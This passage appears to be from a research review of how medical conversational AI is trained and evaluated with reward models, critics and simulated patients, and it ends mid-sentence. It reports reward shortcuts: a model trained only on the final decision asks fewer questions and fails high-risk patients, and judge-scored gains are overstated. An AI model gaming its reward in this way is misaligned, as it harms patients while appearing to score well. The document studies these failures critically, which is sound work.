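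The conversation has some faults. The model keeps asking two or three questions at a time, even though Wendi answers only one. It asks about her allergies and, in the same message, whether anyone in her family has had unexplained swelling. She mentions penicillin, and the model never repeats the family question, although its list of possible diagnoses includes a hereditary cause. When it asks whether she smokes, drinks or uses drugs, she replies "No, nothing else," although she drinks at weekends according to her case file.

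The ending is more worrying. The model tells Wendi that it can't give a final diagnosis and that a provider will be with her shortly. It doesn't tell her to stop taking the pill, to go to hospital, or what to do if her breathing gets worse. That advice is in a file she can't see. Leaving it out is fine if a clinician arrives within minutes, but dangerous otherwise, because her swelling could close her airway.

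### How the ratings become one number

The reward may have encouraged that silence, since it includes a penalty of 2 points for revealing the clinician's treatment plan to the patient. It has two parts, a clinical score and a set of penalties. Gemini 3.1 Pro produces the clinical score in separate calls, each covering one topic and receiving only the relevant records and the true case. This should prevent a warm tone from raising the mark for drug treatment. The training program rescales each rating to run from 0 to 1, averages the ratings within each topic and combines them:

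reward = 3 × (2/9 × diagnosis + 3/9 × management + 1/9 × communication + 1/9 × documentation + 1/9 × intake + 1/9 × style) − penalties.

Intake measures how fully the model asked about symptoms, medication, lifestyle and exposures. Style covers natural questioning, avoiding repetition and ending the conversation properly.

Suppose a consultation scores 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 0.5 and 1 on these topics, in that order. The weighted scores are 2/9, 2.25/9, 0.5/9, 0.75/9, 0.5/9 and 1/9, which add up to 7/9, so the reward is 2.33. If the notes also mention a symptom that the patient never reported, a penalty of 2 cuts the reward to 0.33.

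Recommending something harmful loses 3 points, enough to cancel out a perfect consultation. In adversarial cases, missing a red flag (a warning sign of something dangerous) or underrating the urgency also loses 3 points, and failing to ask a required safety question loses 2. The penalties together can't exceed 3 points. A completely wrong diagnosis directly lowers the reward by only 0.67, a third of the penalty for inventing a symptom, though it will usually lower the management score as well. The developers have clearly chosen to punish fabrication more than honest error.

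The reward also includes a length penalty, which starts at 0.1 points at 30 turns and rises to 1 point at 40. Without it, the model went through every symptom it could list instead of following up a suspicion. Because the penalty counts turns rather than questions, it probably encourages the model to ask several questions at once, and none of the judge's scales specifically covers the number of questions per turn. Oncologists who later reviewed 100 of the trained model's consultations named asking several questions at once as a recurring fault. They worried that it could overwhelm someone facing a possible cancer diagnosis and lead to incomplete answers.

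Over the first 100 training steps, the median consultation grew from about 18 to 23 turns. Documentation reached its ceiling almost at once. Intake, the weakest area at the start, improved fastest and levelled off after about 75 steps. Communication improved slowly and was still rising at the end.

### The same model before and after

Liévin and colleagues tested Gemini 3.5 Flash with and without the training. The table covers 200 new ordinary cases and 200 new adversarial ones from the same generator. The first row shows the number of consultations in which the diagnosis scored at least 4 out of 5.

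| Measure | Ordinary: before → after | Adversarial: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Good diagnosis | 86.4% → 88.4% | 81.0% → 88.0% |
| Management, 1–5 | 3.98 → 4.52 | 3.94 → 4.51 |
| Responding to emotions, 1–5 | 2.63 → 3.06 | 2.74 → 3.57 |
| Social and lifestyle history, 1–5 | 1.31 → 2.64 | 1.57 → 2.67 |
| Missed a critical question | – | 65.5% → 43.5% |
| Missed a red flag | – | 45.5% → 31.5% |
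| Recommended something harmful | – | 21.5% → 16.5% |
| Underrated the urgency | – | 4.0% → 4.5% |

The 31% relative fall in missed red flags is too large to put down to chance. The gain in diagnosis is less certain, because the margins of error overlap even in the adversarial cases. Some scores also remain low despite improving. With ordinary patients, the model's communication score only just reached 3, which on the judge's scale means professional but formulaic.

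Liévin and colleagues present the results as progress against premature closure, the habit of settling on a diagnosis before gathering enough information. It is among the most common causes of diagnostic error in human doctors. The figures support this claim of progress, but they also show that a good diagnosis can hide the habit. After training, 88% of the adversarial consultations produced a good diagnosis, yet 43.5% missed a critical question, so at least 31% did both. A judge that scored only the diagnosis would have rewarded those consultations.

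The judging system that supplied the training reward also produced all these scores, and the researchers say this test mainly shows that the model learned what the reward measured.

ResidencyRL's one ablation tested whether good examples in the prompt would work as well as training. It put five complete consultations into the untrained model's prompt. When the examples were the untrained model's own best consultations, performance fell on all four measures, including diagnosis. When they came from among the best consultations produced during training, the intake score rose from 0.40 to 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.62 for the trained model. These examples alone provided more than half of the trained model's improvement in history-taking, but under a fifth of its improvement in management and none in diagnosis. The resulting consultations were also longer than the trained model's,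 at 22.3 turns against 19.9.

The researchers didn't make the more relevant comparison with a Gemini 3.5 Flash fine-tuned on criticised and replayed consultations, as Google had done with AMIE, so the study can't show that a reward works better than a critic. They also didn't remove parts of the training, such as the adversarial cases or the length penalty, to see which ones mattered.

### What physicians preferred

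The best evidence comes from cases clinicians designed. Google ran the trained and untrained versions of the model inside software its researchers had already tuned for the untrained version, which left less room for training to improve the results. Board-certified physicians then compared 97 pairs of consultations without knowing which version had produced which. They preferred the trained version overall in 87.6% of pairs and the untrained one in 10.3%.

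They preferred the trained model's information gathering in 90.7% of pairs, its management plan in 75.3% and its diagnosis in 66.0%. On empathy, 62% of pairs were ties, and the trained model won most of the rest. The largest gain was in the interview, where AMIE had only matched human doctors, and that gain is hard to explain as a preference for warm language.

One case was a man who had struggled to speak twice that morning, a possible sign of a brief interruption in blood supply to part of the brain. His wife had noticed that his face looked strange during the attacks. The untrained model asked a single three-part question and ended the consultation. Its notes listed high blood pressure, diabetes and drugs for both, none of which the man had mentioned. The trained model took about ten turns, learned that he did have these conditions and that his father had died of a stroke, and sent him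 to the emergency department. The reviewing physician preferred the second consultation but questioned whether, in such an emergency, a system should take a fuller history, as a reward for thorough intake encourages it to do, or send the patient to hospital at once.

The physicians' votes also provide a check on the automatic scores. In the 85 pairs where physicians preferred the trained model, an automatic judge typically put it 0.61 points ahead on a five-point scale. In the other 12, the judge still put the trained model ahead, typically by 0.31. Liévin and colleagues think this is probably because they trained the model against similar judges. The automatic scores therefore overstate the benefit of training, but they still carry some information, since the lead was larger in the pairs where physicians also preferred the trained model.

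Gemini models play the doctor, the patient and the judge, and Gemini also wrote the training cases. If Gemini misrepresents how a frightened person describes chest pain, no part of the training would correct the error. The doctor model may also have adapted to the habits of one simulated patient, just as a player in the balloon game could learn to bargain with GPT-3.5-Turbo in particular. Physicians found nearly all the simulated conversations realistic, but these may still not be typical of conversations with real patients.

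### Cases from elsewhere

Two outside tests, AgentClinic and CRAFT-MD, have their own cases, simulated patients and scoring. The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AgentClinic, cases in the style of medical exams | 81.4 | 85.6 |
| AgentClinic, cases from hospital records | 53.5 | 60.0 |
| CRAFT-MD, reading the complete case | 81.3 | 84.5 |
| CRAFT-MD, interviewing the patient | 58.1 | 62.8 |

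All four changes are in the right direction, but the researchers report that none was statistically significant by itself. The CRAFT-MD results also complicate the claim that training mainly taught the model to interview, because most of the gain also appeared when the model read the complete case. The untrained model was 23.2 points less accurate when it had to question the patient than when it read the complete case, and the trained model was still 21.7 points less accurate.

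Results were stronger on 120 cases with three visits each, which Google had developed for AMIE's successor. The management reasoning score rose from 80.1% to 88.4% and the communication score from 83.7% to 92.2%, while a combined score for diagnosis and management barely changed. In 300 cancer cases, a speciality not covered in training, the trained model scored higher overall in 42.9% and lower in 18.6%, with no clear difference in safety. But Gemini 3.1 Pro judged both tests, so these results should be discounted for the same reason as the earlier ones. The gains were smallest in tests where neither the patient nor the scoring came from Google's own system.

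### Shortcuts when only the decision counts

In November 2026, Murphy and Saenz examined what GRPO does when the reward covers only the final decision and the number of questions. They built three simplified tasks: approving a repeat prescription, assessing chest or abdominal pain, and setting the dose of a blood thinner. The model asks about one finding at a time, and a program answers "present" or "absent". When the model commits to an action, it receives

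reward = value of the action − 0.03 × number of questions.

An action worth 0.90 after three questions therefore earns 0.81. Because the researchers wrote all the rules, they could calculate the best strategy exactly. The table shows the results for chest and abdominal pain, where that strategy averages about 3.9 questions.

| Version of the model | Average reward | Reward in high-risk cases | Questions |
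|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.251 | 0.160 | 2.5 |
| Rewarded for the decision only | 0.285 | 0.098 | 1.8 |
| Also rewarded for informative questions | 0.313 | 0.157 | 2.1 |

When only the decision was rewarded, the average score rose, but the model asked fewer questions and did worse with the patients in most danger. In one abdominal emergency, the best strategy is to check four findings and order emergency treatment, which earns 0.83. The trained model most often asked one question and admitted the patient to hospital without emergency treatment, which earned 0.17. That middle course works tolerably for most patients, so the average didn't reveal the problem.

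Only two of the 60 test patients were high-risk, so the fall from 0.160 to 0.098 illustrates the effect but doesn't reliably measure it. But the prescription task showed the same pattern. The starting model had already learned careful questioning from examples, and reinforcement learning removed that caution. Its average reward rose from 0.318 to 0.431, while its questions dropped from 2.8 to 1.3 and its reward in high-risk cases fell from 0.195 to 0.032.

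The version in the last row used a dense reward, which gives credit for intermediate steps. Each answer that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition earned a bonus proportional to the reduction. This helped most with moderately ill patients, but the size of the bonus had to be chosen carefully. In the dosing task, where the best strategy is to ask about 2.8 questions, the model asked 1.2 with a small bonus and 4.1 with a large one. The bonus also rewards any reduction in uncertainty, even one that wouldn't change the treatment.

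ResidencyRL also gives a single score at the end, yet its interviews got longer, probably because the score rewards a complete intake, penalizes missed critical questions in adversarial cases and doesn't penalize length before turn 30. Murphy and Saenz's bonus also goes into one total for the whole conversation. So whether the reward takes any account of the questions seems to matter more than whether feedback arrives at every turn. Neither study tested this directly, and the two differ greatly in model size and in how realistic the patients are.

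### Doctor-R1: a score for every turn

Doctor-R1 (Lai et al., 2025) scores every doctor turn. The doctor, patient and judge are all based on Qwen3-8B, a small model. The judge rates each turn from −5 to +5 on eight qualities, including safety, reasoning, information gathering and empathy. A negative safety rating sets that turn's reward to −1, whatever the other ratings, and a negative rating for reasoning or medical accuracy sets it to −0.75. Otherwise the reward is a weighted average of the ratings. The diagnosis earns a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 at the end of the conversation. The doctor can also consult two similar situations from earlier conversations that earned high scores.

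On MAQuE, a test with simulated patients, the model's diagnostic accuracy rose from 49% to 60% and its empathy score from 43.2 to 93.8 out of 100. Without the per-turn rewards, the figures were 52% and 63.2, so those rewards seem to have contributed much of both gains. Empathy rose far more than accuracy, which fits the concern that training on a mixed score will improve whatever is easiest to improve. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored only 47.8 for empathy but was more accurate, at 67%.

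The overriding safety penalty reduced unsafe responses from 1.8% to 0.8%, about five fewer in 500 test cases, as measured by the same judge used to train the model. That judge's rankings correlated only weakly with those of two physicians, at about 0.24, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

Lai and colleagues also report that GRPO beat both supervised fine-tuning and PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. This comparison would fill a gap in ResidencyRL, but the figures are doubtful. All 13 PPO scores reappear in the paper as the scores of a version with a simpler way of finding past conversations. The average score for fine-tuning, and three others, reappear as the results of training with 10,000 simulated patients. Either some of these numbers are wrong, or the same experiments were used for both purposes, in which case the comparisons changed more than the algorithm.

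Scoring each turn can catch unsafe omissions, as one of the paper's failure cases shows. A patient with a slipped disc reported severe pain that medication hadn't relieved. Doctor-R1 suggested a specialist and asked about numbness, tingling and weakness in the legs, but not about bladder or bowel control. Losing that control can mean that the disc is crushing the nerves at the base of the spine. The judge gave the reply 4 out of 5 for medical accuracy and −3 for safety, so its reward was −1. A score for the diagnosis alone would have missed the omission, because the patient already had the right diagnosis.

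## Whether gains with simulated patients carry over to real people

In ResidencyRL and Doctor-R1, language models played the patients during training and in most of the tests. The simulated patients answer immediately, from a case file that already picks out the important facts. Real people forget things, misread questions and type slowly, and some want to talk about something other than the complaint they booked for.

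A before-and-after comparison can still be valid when the simulated patient is unrealistic, because an error that affects both scores equally cancels out, as it does with a judge. But the gain shrinks with real people when the model has learned something that works only on the simulator, such as relying on every question to get an honest and relevant answer. To detect this, researchers have to check whether simulated and real scores rise and fall together as a system changes, and few have had enough real conversations to do so.

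### A simulated user trained to pass as real

In *DIAL*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) used up to 160,000 real sessions with Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI. They first prompted general models to play the users, but these simulated users were too agreeable. They disagreed with the chatbot too rarely and talked about changing their behaviour too often, and those played by GPT-4o were almost never aggressive towards it. As a result, chatbots showed fewer faults with the simulated users than with real people.

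The researchers therefore fine-tuned a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to write what real users had written. Its prompt contained a user's profile, summaries of earlier sessions and a summary of the session to imitate. This made the simulated users much less compliant, but their language became repetitive. DIAL corrects that with a second model, the discriminator, which acts as a judge of the user instead of the chatbot:

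1. The simulated user talks to a range of chatbots.
2. The discriminator learns to tell these sessions from real ones. After each user message, it estimates the probability p that the session is real.
3. Each message receives a reward for how far it moved that estimate: rₜ = log[pₜ/(1 − pₜ)] − log[pₜ₋₁/(1 − pₜ₋₁)]. A message that lowers p from 0.5 to 0.2 earns −1.39.
4. At the two messages with the lowest rewards, the simulator writes eight alternatives. It then learns to prefer a message with a positive reward to one with a negative reward.
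5. The cycle repeats with a new discriminator, because the old one has learned to spot only the old simulator's habits.

The table compares GPT-4o with the fine-tuned simulator before and after DIAL. The last two rows cover 14 chatbots that had talked to both simulated and real users.

| Measure | GPT-4o, prompted | Fine-tuned only | After two rounds of DIAL | After three rounds | Perfect match |
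|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different words as a share of all words | 0.408 | 0.382 | 0.439 | 0.461 | 0.499 |
| Similarity of messages to real ones, 0–1 | 0.128 | 0.944 | 0.984 | 0.974 | 1 |
| How often people picked out the real session | – | 67% | 56% | 55% | 50% |
| Correlation between simulated and real failure rates | 0.484 | 0.528 | 0.818 | 0.781 | 1 |
| Mismatch in the kinds of failure | 1.566 | 0.671 | 0.318 | 0.148 | 0 |

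A correlation of 0.818 would be high enough to identify the better of two very different chatbots, but perhaps not of two similar ones. Because the estimate is based on 14 chatbots, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.94. A Llama model with no fine-tuning reached 0.629, higher than the version fine-tuned on real sessions, which suggests that these rankings depend heavily on luck.

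GPT-5 judged what counted as a failure, and a human reader agreed with only 45% of the problems it flagged. Because it scored both simulated and real sessions, some of the correlation between the two may reflect its biases. If it marks down one chatbot's phrasing, for example, that chatbot will score badly with both kinds of user.

The evidence for realism is also limited. Only four people, all from the team, tried to pick out the real sessions, and with 100 comparisons per simulator, the fall from 67% to 55% could be due to chance. The simulator was also easier to detect in long conversations. After the second round of DIAL, a discriminator that had read 25 turns was still correct about 90% of the time. AMIE's training consultations averaged 21 turns, so medical dialogues are long enough for the imitation to begin to fail.

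The paper's most directly relevant result for critic loops is in an appendix. Slingshot AI fine-tuned three chatbots on simulated conversations to reduce their mistakes, then compared them with the old versions in real use. The figures are the percentage of chatbot messages with a problem.

| Chatbot built on | Simulated users: before → after | Real users: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 2.65 → 3.25 | 2.71 → 3.56 |
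| Llama | 2.42 → 2.87 | 2.32 → 2.64 |
| GPT | 1.78 → 2.13 | 1.54 → 1.42 |

The training failed to improve the chatbots for real users. The Qwen chatbot got significantly worse, and the changes in the other two could be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues write that results with simulated and real users changed in the same direction for all three chatbots, but this was not true of the GPT chatbot. Even so, the simulator, in the version from before DIAL, correctly predicted the one clear change, the Qwen chatbot's decline. The simulator was more useful for testing chatbots than for producing their training data.

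Compliant simulated users can also make a system look successful. Zhu and colleagues repeated part of the work on MultiWOZ, the collection of booking conversations that DarwinTOD used, with software that counts a conversation as successful when the simulated user completes it. The success rate was 99.1% with a prompted user, 98.3% with a fine-tuned one, and 93.0% with one that had three rounds of DIAL. The researchers suspect that 93.0% is closest to the truth, but they had no live customers to confirm this with.

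### Patients written from stereotypes

Simulated patients may each sound just like a real person but, as a group, not represent any real population. *AI Patient Simulators Train Doctors on Biased Stereotypes* (Yesil, 2026) describes a preprint about simulated patients for training medical students. The researchers ran 4,320 conversations about pre-exposure prophylaxis, medicine that prevents HIV infection. They used a fixed set of questions and varied six demographic factors in 216 combinations.

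Anal sex appeared in 100% of the gay men's cases, 83% of the bisexual men's and 3% of the heterosexual men's. Some difference is realistic, and Yesil gives no rates for real patients to show how large the exaggeration is. But at a rate of 100%, a doctor who knows a patient is gay learns nothing by asking whether he has anal sex. A doctor model trained on these cases would also gain almost nothing by asking heterosexual men about their sexual behaviour, and reinforcement learning might well teach it to stop asking. It would then miss the men whose risk doesn't match their profile.

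The bias entered through both the written cases and the live role-play, sometimes in opposite directions. The model wrote women as heavier drinkers in the cases but played them as lighter drinkers in conversation, so the dialogues looked balanced. A critic that reads only the dialogues would miss both errors. Demographics predicted five of nine improvised answers when the model both wrote and played the patient, but only two with control cases, which suggests that careful case-writing removes much of the bias.

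ResidencyRL's use of population statistics should prevent an implausible mix of patients, but Gemini could still introduce stereotypes when it writes the cases and plays the patients. A model that chooses the patients itself may rely only on associations between demographics and diseases. According to Scimex's *New AI models still reproduce racial and gender stereotypes in medicine*, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces showed it picking demographics because it linked them with a disease, without referring to figures on who gets it.

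The audit covered one medical topic, so its percentages don't apply to headaches or chest pain. But other developers could use the same method of changing one demographic detail, keeping the rest of the case fixed and seeing which answers change.

### The same students with an AI patient and a human one

In Yanagita (2026), 48 medical students in Japan interviewed patients played by GPT-4o over text and by a physician in person. Each student met the same two cases, depression and appendicitis, in both formats. Students used the two formats in randomised order, at least three days apart. Two specialists then rated the interviews.

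The students averaged 22.7 points with the AI patient and 23.9 with the human one. The difference of 1.24 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The students also scored higher on history-taking with the human. But they felt more actively engaged in taking the history with the AI, rating themselves 6.2 out of 7 compared with 5.8.

This trial doesn't show whether a doctor model trained on simulated patients will cope with real ones. The interviewers were students, the human patient was an actor, and nobody measured what the students did with real patients afterwards. The trial also changed both the patient and the medium, since the simulated patient typed while the actor spoke and could be seen. Yanagita suggests that the missing non-verbal cues may explain part of the gap.

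The study does show that an interviewer's score depends on the kind of patient, so a developer can't compare a model's score with simulated patients to a doctor's score with actors. The students did slightly worse with an AI patient, which suggests that AI patients don't always inflate an interviewer's score.

### Good advice that people didn't use

A much larger experiment looked at what people do with a medical chatbot's help. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK one or two of ten written scenarios each, such as one in which a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. Participants named the conditions they thought relevant and chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, and a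 control group used whatever they normally would, such as an internet search.

The table shows how often at least one relevant condition came up at each stage.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model's replies to a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Person's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

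The control group did better than all three, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. People with and without a chatbot were about equally accurate in choosing what to do, at 43% overall, although the models alone had chosen correctly 56.3% of the time.

The table shows two separate losses. About 26 percentage points were lost because the model never mentioned a relevant condition to the person. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that the first message left out necessary information in 16. The person added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. When two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

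At least another 34 points were lost after the model had mentioned the right condition. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. People then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose among the suggestions hardly better than chance.

Training like ResidencyRL's addresses the first loss by teaching a model to ask about what the patient hasn't mentioned. It does much less about the second. Neither ResidencyRL's reward nor AMIE's training filter depends on what the patient decides to do next, so a doctor model could earn full marks for a plan that the patient misunderstands.

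### Simulated users failed to predict the human results

Bean and colleagues then replaced the people with a language model. It received the same scenarios, consulted the same chatbots and answered the same questions in 300 conversations. The simulated users identified a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and the right course of action in 57.3%. A developer who relied on the simulated users would have expected the chatbots to help people find a relevant condition nearly twice as often as they did.

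The simulation also failed to show which scenarios people would find difficult. For each chatbot, the researchers fitted a line relating human accuracy to simulated accuracy across the ten scenarios. A slope of 1 would mean that the two rose together point for point. The slopes were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20 for choosing a course of action. For identifying conditions, they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so people did no better on the scenarios where simulated users did well.

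Part of the reason may be that the simulated users hardly varied. In 26 of 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, either all ten simulated users chose the right course of action or none did. Real people given the same scenario made many different choices. Running more copies of one simulated patient would make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the result for real people.

This does not necessarily contradict DIAL, because the two studies measured different things. Zhu and colleagues counted faults in the chatbot's messages and used a simulator trained on real sessions. Bean and colleagues measured the user's decision and used a prompted model with no such training. Quite possibly, a good simulator can predict what a chatbot will do wrong but not what people will do with its advice.

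The experiment also differed from real illness in that participants acted out a scenario and had no symptoms or fear. The models date from 2024, and Bean and colleagues treat the results as a lower bound for newer models, but doubt that better medical knowledge alone would close the gap. All three models were general chatbots with no training in interviewing patients, so a system that asks good questions might do considerably better.

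### AMIE with real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with people with real complaints. Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston ran the study at the hospital's primary care practice from April to November 2025. *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) announced the study's publication in The Lancet in October 2026.

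The study can't show whether training on criticised consultations helps real people, because the system it tested was called AMIE but didn't have the critic-based training. It ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with no medical fine-tuning. Prompts guided it through five phases, from intake to closing the conversation, while it kept notes on the patient, its working diagnoses, missing information and a draft plan. The developers refined the prompts using clinicians' comments and simulated patients, so simulation did play some part in the system's development.

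Patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. It took a history, suggested possible diagnoses and, if they asked, offered next steps to discuss with their doctor. The doctor was meant to receive the transcript and a summary before the visit. Of 114 people who started, 100 finished the chat and 98 of them attended the appointment.

Two people had to leave the study partway through the chat because one had a pregnancy-related concern and the other a mental health concern, both of which the study excluded. Each wanted to discuss something other than the complaint on the clinic's schedule. A simulated patient based on a vignette would do that only if someone had written it into the vignette.

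For each chat, one of seven physicians watched live through a shared screen. The physicians had instructions to stop the chat if the patient asked, or if they saw a risk of harm to anyone, serious distress caused by the AI, or potential clinical harm. Afterward, the physician talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes.

No chat met the criteria for stopping. Brodeur and colleagues list three occasions when the physician stepped in with a remark. One physician asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, one explained when to seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE's error in treating a past operation as upcoming. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports more, with corrections or additions in up to six chats, as well as one made-up statement. The counts may differ because the two accounts define a correction differently.

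### How good the diagnoses were

Three internists worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records eight weeks later. AMIE had listed that diagnosis, or something very close, in 88 of 98 cases (90%). It was among the first three suggestions in 73 cases and was the top suggestion in 55 (56%).

These are good results for a system that couldn't examine anyone or open a medical record, but they may slightly overstate AMIE's accuracy. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the diagnosis, and the record often contained only the judgment of a doctor who might have read AMIE's suggestions first. If that doctor adopted a diagnosis from AMIE's list, AMIE would be scored as correct. In 57% of the 44 surveys from doctors who had read AMIE's material, the doctor reported that it had definitely or probably changed what they did. Accuracy tended to be a little lower in the 46 cases with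 a confirming test, but it was still high, so this effect can't explain most of the result.

Other physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the patients' doctors, without being told which was which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but the doctors' plans were significantly more practical and cost-effective. AMIE had outperformed doctors on most measures in its earlier studies with patient actors, but those studies favoured AMIE because the doctors had to work by text chat. This study favoured the doctors about as clearly, because they saw patients as usual and also had the transcript.

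Real patients in the study tended to rate AMIE's conversation lower than actors had in the earlier studies, even though the model was newer, which hints that actors' ratings may not match those of real patients. Fewer than half of the patients felt that AMIE was honest and trustworthy or would keep their information confidential. Physicians gave higher ratings than patients on all four qualities that both groups rated, including empathy. A critic or judge that learns from physicians' ratings of transcripts could therefore overestimate how favorably patients view a conversation, although patients and physicians often disagree about human consultations too.

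Patients' attitudes to AI improved after the chat, and doctors found the material helpful for preparing in 75% of the 44 surveys. But the study had no comparison group of patients assigned to an ordinary visit or a simple questionnaire, so we can't tell whether AMIE made care better, safer or quicker. The patients also knew that a physician was watching, which may have made them more cooperative.

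### What zero safety stops can rule out

Suppose that a fraction p of all such conversations would need stopping. If the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing none in 98 is

(1 − p)⁹⁸.

With a true rate of 1%, the chance is 37%, so a clean record would be unremarkable. With a rate of 3%, it is still 5%. Statisticians usually take 5% as the cut-off, and solving for it gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/98) ≈ 0.030.

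The true rate of stops could therefore be as high as about 3%, or 30 in every 1,000 conversations. Using all 100 completed chats barely changes this limit. The most likely rate is much lower, but a developer would need about 3,000 conversations without a stop to show that it is below one in 1,000.

Even the 3% figure is optimistic. Halfway through, the team replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses were slow, so each model handled only about 50 patients, and the limit for 50 patients is nearly 6%. Strictly speaking, every future change of model would restart the count.

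Stops are also an imperfect measure of harm, because the supervising physicians could interrupt only for dangers they recognised, and an omitted question is harder to notice than a bad answer. Their remarks about emergencies show that they sometimes felt something was missing but didn't end the chat. Counting the three remarks instead of stops gives a rate of 3%, with a plausible range that extends to almost 9%.

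The calculation applies only to patients like those in the study. Clinic staff had already sent away anyone who needed emergency care. Participants were adults with English as their primary language, a single complaint and a laptop or desktop computer, and they were younger on average than the clinic's other urgent care patients. None of them went on to emergency care, so the study didn't test the most important decision for an unsupervised system, which is whether to send a patient to emergency care. Most of the simulated patients with poor English who caused problems for the first version of AMIE would have been ineligible.

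### Evidence needed before unsupervised use

Testing whether a critic-trained medical system's gains carry over to real patients requires a trial that randomly assigns them to the trained model or to the same model without that training, with physicians supervising both. Random assignment is needed because a real patient's conversation can't be replayed with the other model. A third group receiving ordinary care would show whether either version is worth using.

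Such a trial would have to be much larger than the clinic study. If 2% of patients came to harm with the untrained model and 1% with the trained one, the trial would need roughly 2,300 patients in each group to detect the difference reliably. It could detect differences in interview quality with far fewer patients, and those would be a sensible first target, but they wouldn't show whether the trained model is safer.

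Researchers should also track what happens after the chat, since Bean and colleagues' experiment shows why a correct diagnosis in the transcript isn't enough. For the man with morning headaches, the outcome to measure is whether he leaves the house and has the boiler checked. A trial could ask patients the next day what they understood and did, then compare their answers with the final diagnosis in their records.

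Before the trial, the developers should run the same comparison in their simulator and publish the prediction. Slingshot AI's failed training shows that this can be informative even when the result is disappointing. Several trials would show how much of a simulated gain usually carries over to real patients, and trials of later versions might then need fewer participants. There is not yet enough evidence to rely on a simulator built only from prompts and vignettes in this way.

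Emergencies need a separate study in a place where patients see a clinician promptly whatever the AI recommends. The same goes for pregnancy, mental health and patients who struggle to describe their symptoms in writing. If the system will be available on phones at night, the study should include people who would use it that way.

Supervision can then decrease in stages. Brodeur and colleagues mention Mo, a chatbot from the health company Alan, whose replies a physician must rate within 15 minutes. Such checks are cheaper than live observation and still catch some mistakes before they cause harm. They also show how often a physician has to correct the system. That rate would be a better basis for reducing supervision further than a count of stopped chats.

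An unsupervised system must also detect when to hand a patient over to a doctor, and its own confidence may be a poor guide. AMIE's confidence rose during its clinic conversations by a similar amount whether its final list of diagnoses was right or wrong. A rule that called a doctor only when confidence was low would have missed many of AMIE's mistakes. The trigger needs to be something else, such as a fixed list of dangerous symptoms or a separate model, and researchers would have to test it on conversations where AMIE was wrong but highly confident.

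## How the cases compare revised with unrevised dialogue

Percentages from different critic studies are hard to compare because the researchers revised different things, started from different baselines and used different judges. The table lists the main cases. A test isolates the critic's effect if the two versions of the dialogue differ only in whether the model received the critic's feedback.

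| Case | What changed | What the critic knew | Compared with | Who judged | Isolates the critic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | Single reply | Conversation and a written principle | First reply; revision without a written critique | Models trained on human choices | Partly: the rewriting instruction already listed likely faults |
| Self-Refine | Single reply | Conversation and ten qualities | First draft | A GPT model and the researchers | No |
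| PsyProbe, Park and colleagues | The question in a reply | Recent conversation, missing information, candidate questions | Plain GPT-4o; the system without critic or candidate questions | Participants and a counsellor; similarity to the counsellor's replies | No |
| Balloon game | Whole negotiation | Transcript | First game; replay with random tips | Sale price | Partly: no replay without tips |
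| DarwinTOD | Written strategies | Output of the previous module | Same system without critiques | Automatic checks of the task | Partly: fewer rewrites without critiques |
| AMIE, Tu and colleagues | Whole consultation | Transcript, vignette and diagnosis | First consultation | AMIE | No: the doctor remembered the first consultation |
| Critic trained on utility, Yu and colleagues | Single reply | Conversation and first reply | First reply; rewriting without a critique | GPT-4 | Yes |
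| Whole-chain critic, Kim and colleagues | Piece of writing | Request and draft | No critique; generic advice; critique of another text | Automatic evaluator | Yes, but not in dialogue |
| ResidencyRL, Liévin and colleagues | The model's training | No critic; the judge knew the full case | Same model untrained | Physicians and Gemini | No critic to isolate |

The tests with the best controls used single texts, where adding a condition requires only one more rewrite. AMIE's critic had the most information and a whole consultation to improve, but its test on 1,142 simulated consultations had no control in which the model tried again without critique. In these comparisons, people judged whole conversations only for PsyProbe and ResidencyRL, and neither result shows the effect of a critic alone.

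In the cases that include a control, the critic's share of the gain varies widely. It was zero in the balloon game, where random tips worked as well as the critic's, about 30% for the best critic in Yu and colleagues' dialogue test, and about two thirds for Kim and colleagues' critic. Both of those teams had trained their critics on the revisions that followed, whereas the balloon critic was an ordinary prompted model. The tasks differ too much to conclude that training explains the difference.

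### What each baseline can show

| Compare the revised dialogue with | To find out |
|---|---|
| The same model without feedback | Whether the new version is better at all |
| A second attempt without a critique | Whether criticism helps, or only trying again |
| A second attempt with generic advice | Whether the critic needs to read this conversation |
| The best of several attempts at equal cost | Whether criticism is a good use of the computing time |
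| A model fine-tuned on unrevised dialogues | Whether training on revisions beats ordinary practice |

If all conditions start from the same first drafts, the gain splits into parts. Let S₀ be the score of the first drafts, S₁ the score after rewriting without a critique, S₂ after generic advice and S₃ after the critic's comments. Then

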